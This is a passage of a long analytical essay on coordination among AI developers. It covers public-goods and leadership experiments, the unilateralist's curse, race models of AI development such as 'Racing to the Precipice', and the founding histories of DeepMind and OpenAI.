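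Cartwright and colleagues mainly blamed the leaders. When a leader picked 7, followers picked 5.5 on average, compared with an average choice of 3.0 in groups of four without a leader. But leaders picked 7 in only 162 of 480 rounds, and picked 1 in 116. Their caution is understandable, since the lowest choice sets the result for the whole group, and a leader who picks 7 gets almost nothing if a single follower picks 1. Followers also tended to pick slightly lower numbers than their leader, which reduced the group's result.

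Talk alone seems to work less well in larger groups. In an earlier experiment that Cartwright and colleagues describe, a leader read a prepared statement after the second round, encouraging everyone to coordinate. It worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. Other experimenters got better results by letting players communicate before the game, letting them choose whether to take part, or temporarily raising the rewards for coordination. Players also coordinate more easily when they see everyone's choices and not just the lowest. For AI, this suggests that inspectors should report what each developer is doing, so that those keeping to a limit can see that most others are too. If developers hear only that someone has broken the limit, they may assume the agreement is collapsing.

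### When many small efforts add up

Public pressure for an AI law mostly follows the sum rule. If 100,000 people write to their representatives, one more letter adds a thousandth of a percent to the total. If legislators respond only once the pressure passes some threshold, that letter almost certainly changes nothing. People who don't write get the same law as those who do. Someone who persuades 1,000 others to write has 1,000 times as much effect as someone who only writes, so individual initiative has little effect under this rule unless it persuades other people to act.

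Economists have tested whether one person can decide a group's outcome by setting an example. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people played in groups of four for 16 rounds. In each round, every player had 25 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 to each of the four players, so contributing one cost its owner 0.6 and gained the group 0.6 overall. Each player ended the round with 40 if everyone contributed everything, and with 25 if nobody contributed. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, whatever the others did.

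Contributions were higher when one player contributed first and the others could see how much. They were higher still when the leader could also exclude people, which suggests that authority adds to the effect of a good example. It made no significant difference whether the same person always led or the players took turns. Installing a leader was itself a coordination problem, and only a minority of the groups that had to do it managed to, even though groups with leaders did much better.

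The general result has held up fairly well. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined individual data from 14 studies with randomly selected leaders. People contributed 38% of their tokens on average without a leader and 51% with one. In the 11 studies that included both kinds of group (369 groups in total), the difference was 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Contributions declined during the games with or without a leader, but leaders didn't cut theirs more than their followers did.

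Leaders contributed 60% of their tokens and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than the people they led, which Eisenkopf and Kölpin call the "leader's curse". Leading may still have been worthwhile, because each follower contributed about 0.7 more tokens for each extra token the leader contributed. In a group of four where each contributed token returns 0.4 to each member, an extra token from the leader would then raise the three followers' contributions by 2.1 in total. The leader would get back 1.24 tokens, for a net gain of 0.24, and each follower would gain 0.54. If nobody followed, the leader would lose 0.6. These figures may overstate the benefit of leading, because some groups may have been more cooperative from the start, which would raise both leaders' and followers' contributions.

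Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, listed five studies in which leaders raised contributions and six in which the effect was weak or not statistically significant. In their own experiment, with 236 people in Munich, two members of each group of four received 0.8 for every token in the pool and the other two received 0.4. Leaders had only a small effect in this unequal game. When players who received 0.4 volunteered to lead, contributions rose significantly, but followers took advantage of them, and fewer low-benefit players volunteered over time. Groups in which nobody volunteered contributed very little.

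Yu and Kocher think that people who benefit unequally disagree about what a fair contribution is. Those who benefit more tend to want equal contributions, and those who benefit less want equal earnings. AI developers could easily disagree in the same way. A company in the lead might propose that everyone slow down equally, while one that is behind might think the leader should slow down more. If so, a developer that slows down first may not persuade its rivals to follow, because they don't agree on what following would mean.

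### How far do student games carry over?

Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled 14 studies, all conducted at universities or research institutes with groups of three to six. The stakes were small, with participants earning an average of £8.82 in the Kent experiment and about €13.70 in the Munich one. A chief executive who pauses a training run may risk billions of dollars of other people's money. Investors can also replace a chief executive, and voters can replace a minister, but no one could remove a participant from an experiment for being too generous.

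Players also knew the rules and payoffs exactly, whereas developers and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much would be lost by delaying it. In the experiments, everyone could see the leader's contribution, and it couldn't be taken back. If a developer announces a pause, rivals may not be able to tell whether it has really stopped training, and the developer could start again a week later. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much an announcement alone would achieve.

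In other respects, companies and states can coordinate more easily than players in these games. Players in most of the games can't talk, sign contracts or ask a court to enforce a promise, whereas companies can negotiate for months and governments can pass laws that bind everyone. The few frontier developers also know who their rivals are and expect to deal with them for years, which gives them more reason to keep their word than strangers have in a ten-round game.

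The finding that larger groups do worse when the outcome depends on whoever contributes least is the most likely to apply to AI companies, because simple arithmetic gives the same result without assuming anything about students. There is good evidence that a leader's example influences people in small groups with similar interests, but the size of the effect doesn't predict what companies would do. Anthropic couldn't use a rise of 11 to 13 percentage points in the share of tokens that students contribute to estimate how much OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic paused first. The closest equivalent to the leader in these experiments would be a chief executive who stops a valuable training run in front of inspectors whom the company's rivals trust.

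## Why do well-meaning people acting alone do too much?

Unlike the players in these experiments, people deciding whether to release an AI model or publish a dangerous finding have to estimate whether it would do more good than harm, and some of them will be wrong. If any one of them can act without the others' agreement, the outcome depends on whoever has the highest estimate of the net benefit, who is also the most likely to have overestimated it.

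Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One scientist, who wants the same thing as his colleagues, disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. His disclosure is a unilateral action, which is an act that has large effects on others and is taken without their agreement.

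### The most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose 20 researchers know of a technique that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publishing would do good, and anyone who makes that mistake will publish. As with the 20 developers and the training limit, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 64%, even though each researcher is right 95% of the time. With 100 researchers, that chance would be over 99%.

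In the model that Bostrom and his co-authors used, an act has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of *N* people sees this value plus a random error *d*, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. A person mistakes a harmful act for a good one if their error is greater than −*V*\*. The probability of this is

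*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*),

and the probability that at least one of the *N* people makes the mistake is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

The table below assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| True value of the act | One person acts | At least one of 5 acts | At least one of 20 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
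| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The unilateralist's curse is worst when an act is only moderately harmful compared with the size of people's errors in judging it. Almost nobody mistakes a plainly terrible idea for a good one. Informed people often disagree a lot about whether to release an AI model, which puts those releases closer to the cases where the curse is worst.

People in this model are unbiased, because they underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it. In a larger group, the average estimate tends to be closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be further above it. The largest overestimate is 1.2 on average with five people and 1.9 with 20. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who thinks the item is worth most wins and often pays too much. Underestimates do less harm, because if an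 act is good and a few people are too cautious, someone else will probably go ahead.

### When anyone can block

When everyone has to agree, groups tend to do too little instead. If each of 20 people can veto a good act and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 64% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors cite treaties that take effect only once every signatory ratifies them, and the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of those vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do the most good.

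*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for AI welfare, treats acting alone and requiring consensus as two ends of a range. Between them, a few people can act together against the judgement of the rest. The table below applies this to the 20 people who are each wrong 5% of the time.

| Supporters needed | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act doesn't |
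|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | below 0.1% |
| 11 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 18 | below 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 19 | below 0.1% | 26% |
| 20 | below 0.1% | 64% |

Requiring even one or two extra supporters for an action removes most of the danger, and so does letting an agreement go ahead despite one or two holdouts. A single government could stop an international limit on AI training from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, and a single developer could break the limit once it was in force.

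### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity. When people are working for the common good and any one of them could act or block, each should become less likely to do so alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. Their paper describes three ways to do this: deliberating together, correcting one's own estimate, and deferring to the group.

The most obvious remedy is deliberation. If the HIV scientists share their evidence and reasoning, the optimist may discover what he has missed. Even partial success helps, because lowering each person's error rate makes it much less likely that anyone in the group will act wrongly. *Digital minds advocacy* describes ten hypothetical organisations that each have a 10% chance of wrongly launching a harmful campaign. The chance that none of them launches it is 35%. If outside criticism and better internal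 checks cut the error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%.

But people can't deliberate together unless they know who else could act, and two laboratories that have secretly made the same discovery may not know about each other. Sometimes the information they would need to share is itself dangerous. And people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

The second remedy needs no communication. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if nobody else is willing to pay as much for it, and bids less as a result. Someone considering acting alone can likewise ask how good the act is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it. If the true values of possible acts vary around zero as much as people's errors do, the only person able to act should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. Under the same assumption, Bostrom and colleagues calculated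 that if two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can act, each should wait for an estimate of about 1.

This correction is harder than it looks because the reasoning can be circular, as the game theory essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes. A scientist who thinks a paper is worth publishing sees that nobody else has published it, infers that the others all think it's a bad idea, and stays silent. But if everyone reasons like this, their silence reveals nothing about what they think, and she may as well trust her own judgement and publish. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish with some probability between zero and one.

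In the essay's numerical example, 15 scientists each form an impression of a paper that is right 75% of the time. If the paper is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and publishing a harmful paper would be as bad as withholding a useful one, a scientist with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. The table compares this with other rules.

| How the group decides | Harmful paper comes out | Useful paper doesn't |
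|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on their own impression | 99% | below 0.1% |
| Everyone corrects for acting alone | 43% | 18% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Correcting for the curse more than halves the chance of a harmful publication, and that chance stays close to 42% even if the number of scientists grows without limit. So perfectly rational altruists wouldn't inevitably publish everything dangerous, contrary to what the simple version of the argument might suggest. But they would still make more mistakes overall than a single scientist deciding for all of them, and far more than if they voted. The essay accepts that Bostrom et al.'s result is correct for people who act on their own judgement without this kind of correction, which the original paper also covers.

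The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person would remove the bias, even a rule that the tallest decides, though few people would accept that one. The paper suggests more plausible rules:

- Follow existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone followed them.
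- Hold a majority vote among those who could act, and abide by the result.
- If no vote is possible, imagine one, and act only if the majority would probably approve.

American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

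Deferring to a group requires deciding who belongs to it. A vote among people who could release a dangerous technology leaves out most of those it would affect. It also leaves out anyone who thought the technology was a bad idea and so never learned how to build it. If only AI companies voted on whether to build a more powerful system, most of the people who object on principle would have no vote. National laws don't solve an international problem, because the country most in favour of an act is the most likely to permit it.

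### Do people correct for the curse?

Experiments suggest that people usually don't correct enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games that members of the public played for money. People tended to act whenever their own evidence made acting look even slightly better, though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. Overall, they acted alone too often, but the fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

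Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation based on one of these experiments, describes the game. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one box, along with the probability, between 51% and 100%, that the clue is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B.

In a group of three, each player should choose B only if a clue pointing to B is at least about 75% likely to be right. In a group of 40, that threshold rises to about 96%. In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, players use thresholds of about 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of 40, or about four points higher when the prize is a dollar instead of a cent. Players in small groups are about as cautious as they should be, or slightly more cautious, but players in large groups are much too bold. If the prize is in box A and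 all 40 players use a 77% threshold, the chance that at least one wrongly imposes box B is 89%. With a 96% threshold, it would be about 6%.

Correction works much better here than in the example with 15 scientists because some players receive nearly conclusive clues, and everyone with weaker evidence can safely leave the decision to them. None of the scientists is ever more than 75% sure. For most questions about AI, nobody has evidence that is close to 96% reliable, so people who are unsure what a model could do in the wrong hands would do better to vote or consult each other than to rely on private correction alone.

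Auction experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in reasoning about what one's own decision would reveal. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theoretical predictions with bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which the seller accepted only bids that met a threshold, and more valuable items had higher thresholds. In one version, ignoring this link should lead people to bid too much, and they bid 3.78 on average when fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. In another, ignoring it should lead people to bid too little, because they overlook that a higher bid would also win more valuable items. They bid 0.74 instead of about 1. In a third, ignoring the link should make no difference, and people bid 2.03 when the prediction was about 2.

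*Rational Unilateralists* cites more encouraging evidence. Firms bidding in US federal auctions have behaved quite rationally, and individual jurors in experiments partly allowed for what it would mean if their votes were decisive. But firms that bid frequently can learn from their losses. A company that releases a powerful AI model has few comparable decisions to learn from, and may not find out for years whether it made a mistake.

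### Institutions and history

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often keep the damage small. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch those. Most new businesses fail, but society still benefits from people who try ideas that the majority thinks worthless. Many countries, or even cities, could afford to cool the climate by putting sulphates into the atmosphere, but they would probably negotiate first.

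Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, because society hasn't yet built protections against them. In the 1920s, for instance, governments weren't equipped to catch the harm from lead in petrol, so its designer should have taken much more care. He thought future AI belonged in all three categories. Ten years later, once people have downloaded an AI model, later testing can't lead to its withdrawal, and the companies' September accord is voluntary.

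History is the hardest test for the principle of conformity. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed it, since dissidents were behind much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in the Vietnam War was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so he would have lost an imaginary vote among them, and the principle would have required him to keep the papers secret. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also admitted that the principle apparently required Galileo to obey the Church, an implication they called "embarrassing".

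They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures. One such failure was Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because they would provide "a touch of home". The rabbits became the country's most hated pest. They also reply that Ellsberg might have won an imaginary vote that included the public. This second reply is rather weak, because anyone who wants to act alone can imagine an electorate that agrees with them.

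Their best reply is that other pressures used to make people far too deferential, so the curse may have offset some of that excess deference. If so, whether the principle helps today depends on how strong those pressures still are. Bostrom and his co-authors think the pressures may have largely disappeared in science, where people win prizes for originality.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressures against acting alone haven't disappeared. People still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, and institutions still punish dissenters, sometimes just by withholding money and promotions. The essay argues that another general reason for inaction would only slow progress, and that anyone who opposes a particular act should point to specific harms. It also argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers,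 and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

Experts in the same field can evidently disagree about whether work is too dangerous to publish, even when none of them wants to cause harm. Researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published the work, though others might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon. Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

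Some of the essay's heroes are poor counterexamples too. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, defied authorities whose goals were opposed to theirs. The curse concerns people who want the same thing. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, is a better counterexample, because the other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live too. But he could try handwashing on one ward, count the deaths and stop if it didn't work. His success is a good reason to let people run small experiments that their colleagues think are silly, but it is weak evidence about irreversible acts that affect everyone.

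### Releasing weights, publishing methods and founding laboratories

The argument assumes that people share the same goals, make independent errors and can do something that is hard to undo. How well it applies to AI depends on how far each assumption holds.

The remedies may fail if people's goals differ. Someone who releases a harmful model for profit hasn't misjudged the common good, and telling them that most experts disagree won't change their incentives. A commenter on the "Mostly Good" essay made a related point about Ellsberg's colleagues, many of whom had taken part in the actions that the papers exposed and so had their own reasons for secrecy.

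Errors are rarely independent, because people in the same field read the same papers and trust the same experts. This weakens the curse but also makes voting less reliable. Suppose 11 of the 20 researchers take their opinion from one expert, who is wrong 5% of the time. That leaves only ten independent opinions, so the chance that somebody publishes the harmful technique falls from 64% to 40%. But the 11 are also a majority, so the vote is now wrong whenever the expert is, whereas before it would almost never have been wrong. Another commenter suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that the group has independent opinions to combine.

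The curse is milder when an act is easy to reverse, though people may still waste effort undoing each other's work. *Digital minds advocacy* also points out that acting alone can be good for the group when the risks are small, or when the person who acts bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits. One example is an employee who risks their job to report a faulty safety test.

Releasing a model's weights fits the argument well in one respect, since nobody can recall the copies. If five developers have similarly capable models, the one least worried about misuse decides when everyone gets access to that level of capability. The argument fits less well if the developers have different goals, as they may. A company might release its weights to attract customers or to weaken a rival that charges for access, and then a better estimate of the risks won't be enough to stop it. Open weights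 also have benefits, such as letting outside researchers study a model. The curse is a reason to expect too many releases, but it doesn't establish that any particular release is a mistake.

Publishing a method is just as hard to undo. People tend to overrate their own ideas, and researchers get credit for being first, so they probably err towards publishing. This makes the problem worse than in the model, where errors are equally likely in either direction. But if several teams are close to the same discovery, publishing it may only bring it forward by a few months.

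Founding an AI laboratory fits the model least well. The model assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, but founders often believe that their own laboratory would be more careful than somebody else's. They also need investors and staff, so they can't act alone. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a founder can approach 100 investors and may need money from only the three most optimistic. Closing a laboratory doesn't take back what its staff have learned or undo its rivals' decisions to move faster. As with the weights, founders may want money or influence as well as a good outcome for the world.

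### Safety work that stays in a drawer

People who worry about AI can also make the opposite mistake, withholding useful safety research because they fear it would speed up AI. They have some reason to fear this, since a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may make them safer but also makes them better products, which brings in money to build larger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has kept some of its research private for years.

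The curse gives a researcher a reason to hold back only if other people could publish the same thing. If she alone has discovered a method, nobody more optimistic can publish it in her place, so she has no reason to demand a higher estimate than usual. If she withholds it, it may be years before anyone else finds it. Suppose publishing the method has a true value of 1, on the same scale as before. She will wrongly withhold it 16% of the time if she publishes whenever her estimate is above zero, but 50% of the time if she waits for an estimate of 1, as she should if four people could publish.

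Internal review can have a similar effect, because it gives several co-authors and managers a veto. If five people each have a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that a useful paper is dangerous, at least one of them will block it 23% of the time. With ten people, the chance rises to 40%. A company that wants to avoid this could let a majority of reviewers decide.

The fear of sole responsibility that Lewis and colleagues found probably has the same effect. A researcher's peers can blame her if her paper helps a company build a more powerful model, but they can't easily blame her for withholding a useful result they have never heard of. For the same reason, nobody knows with much confidence how much good safety work goes unpublished.

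Publishing a safety method can reduce the overall risk even if it speeds up AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that each month sooner that powerful AI arrives raises the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, and that the method would lower it by 0.1 points if developers used it. If they do, publishing reduces the risk as long as it speeds up AI by less than about two weeks. A test that detects whether a model is hiding its goals might well meet that standard, since it does little to make a model more capable. A more efficient way to train large models, discovered by chance during safety research, probably wouldn't.

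## Does one more safety-minded developer slow the AI race or speed it up?

A company started by people who worry about AI may take more care than its rivals, but it also gives those rivals one more competitor to beat. In the best-known model of the race, an extra competitor usually makes a disaster more likely. The model leaves out much of what such founders hope to achieve, so the history of the leading companies matters at least as much as the model does.

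### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

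Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

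Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting the rival win. But the half of races that it would have won anyway are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

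*se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*).

If this is more than 1, both teams take full precautions. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, with no risk of disaster, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But either team could then gain if it alone took fewer precautions, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Halving enmity or doubling *µ* would make both teams fully careful.

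With *n* teams, the safety level is *µ*/(*en*). When *µ* and *e* are both 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, and with five teams it is 80%. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning with its current precautions, so it has less to lose by weakening them.

### Knowing more about rivals

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The table below gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity.

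| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 4 | 5 teams, *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak and takes care if it is strong. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is just enough to discourage the runner-up from cutting corners to overtake it. Two highly capable teams can therefore be very dangerous if they are equally capable.

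Public information is sometimes safer than private information, but never safer than no information. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability, 42% when they know everyone's, and zero when they know nobody's, even their own.

An extra team doesn't always add to the risk. If nobody knows anyone's capability and *µ* is at least *en*, everyone takes full precautions, so a third and a fourth team do no harm when *µ* is 4 and *e* is 1. There is also an exception when teams know only their own capability. Since only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner, more teams can make the race safer. For large *µ*, the chance of disaster in this case is

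(*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*).

At maximum enmity, adding a third team reduces the risk only if *µ* is above about 5, where the risk with two teams is already only about 5%. The exception therefore does little to justify founding a company because the race looks very dangerous.

The result about information depends on teams making a single choice. Developers who can watch each other for years might use information to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to go. When neither firm is ahead, both can pause without a government forcing them to, provided their capabilities aren't too far above a safe level. Beyond that point they race. Hiding capabilities makes this cooperation harder to sustain. This model seems closer to frontier developers' situation than a race with one decision.

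### If the new team is more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that all have the same enmity and make their choices in the same way, so none of them represents a safety-minded newcomer. But the same rules can be applied to a team that always takes full precautions, whatever the others do. The table assumes that *µ* is 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and the ordinary teams have maximum enmity.

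| Teams in the race | Safety level of the ordinary teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.50 | 50% |
| Three ordinary | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two ordinary and one careful | 0.48 | 50% |
| One ordinary and one careful | 0.82 | 12% |

Adding a careful team to two ordinary ones barely changes the risk, because the careful team wins only about 4% of the time. Turning one of the two ordinary teams into a careful one cuts the risk by three-quarters. The remaining ordinary team can take more precautions when its only rival is careful. Changing an existing company therefore reduces risk more than founding a new one, assuming that both have a comparable chance of success. A careful newcomer is also under pressure to give up some of its precautions in order to win more often, and if it gives up as many as the others do, the risk rises to 67%.

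The model leaves out several ways in which a careful newcomer could do good, such as sharing a safety method with its rivals, hiring away their best engineers or persuading a government to regulate them all. It also leaves out ways the newcomer could do harm, such as proving to investors that a technology works. And it has no timeline, so it can't show whether a new competitor makes powerful AI arrive sooner.

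In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI race that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every developer's stake.

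A developer in this model slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The *Nr* term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The other term grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though *π* itself falls. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

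| Developers | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The resulting percentages therefore aren't forecasts. The model does give a reason to expect developers to go faster when there are more of them. It also suggests that one developer's restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule. If only one of the three adopts the rule's pace, the others slow down only part of the way. A small amount of restraint can even make rivals speed up, if the prize is small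 compared with what they would have without the prize.

### Why DeepMind's founders and funders began

DeepMind was the earliest of the three best-known laboratories. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 explicitly to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The philosopher Émile Torres tells the story in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In 2011, Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century", so at least one founder was already worried about what he was trying to build.

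DeepMind's first investors came from a circle that worried about the dangers of AGI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Its founders were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who later campaigned for a worldwide halt to AGI research. After the conference, Hassabis went to Thiel's house to ask for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AGI could threaten humanity's survival.

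Small sums may have mattered a lot in 2010, because few investors took AGI seriously. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "helped DeepMind get funding" when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. Torres thinks DeepMind might not have started without the Summit, or at least not when it did. This is plausible, but nobody knows which investors Hassabis would have approached instead.

### OpenAI's founding emails

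OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Their reasons are unusually well documented because Musk later sued Altman, and the case made many of their emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails along with others that OpenAI released.

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. In June he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern it. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

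OpenAI's founders planned for safety. Altman wanted it to be "a first-class requirement". In an email that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity. Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely and seek a victory for humanity rather than for any one company.

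OpenAI was also competing from the start. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk objected that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and wanted to announce $1 billion. OpenAI raised far less as a non-profit, with under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune (2024). On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

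Musk feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", which in terms of the race model is very high enmity. People who fear what a rival would do with AGI have a stronger reason to cut corners than people who only want to make money. In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, raised the same fear about Musk. They warned him that the structure he was demanding for a new company could give him absolute control of AGI, and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator.

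The emails also include an early warning that the plan might backfire. In January 2016, someone the archive doesn't name wrote to Musk that giving away AI technology could make the world more dangerous. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed.

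Two years later, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, gave Musk a different reason to doubt the strategy. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, he wrote, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free". Google could copy any advance almost immediately and use it on a much larger scale. In Gan's model, by contrast, openness would slow the race if every developer published all its capability findings without delay, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A laboratory that publishes while its largest rival keeps secrets doesn't meet that condition and is in the position Karpathy described.

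By January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with plans for custom hardware, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. In the same email he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also hoped to keep other developers honest by setting an example. I see no reason to doubt his sincerity. But the plan required a company big enough to win, and building one meant competing with other AI developers for the same researchers, chips and investors.

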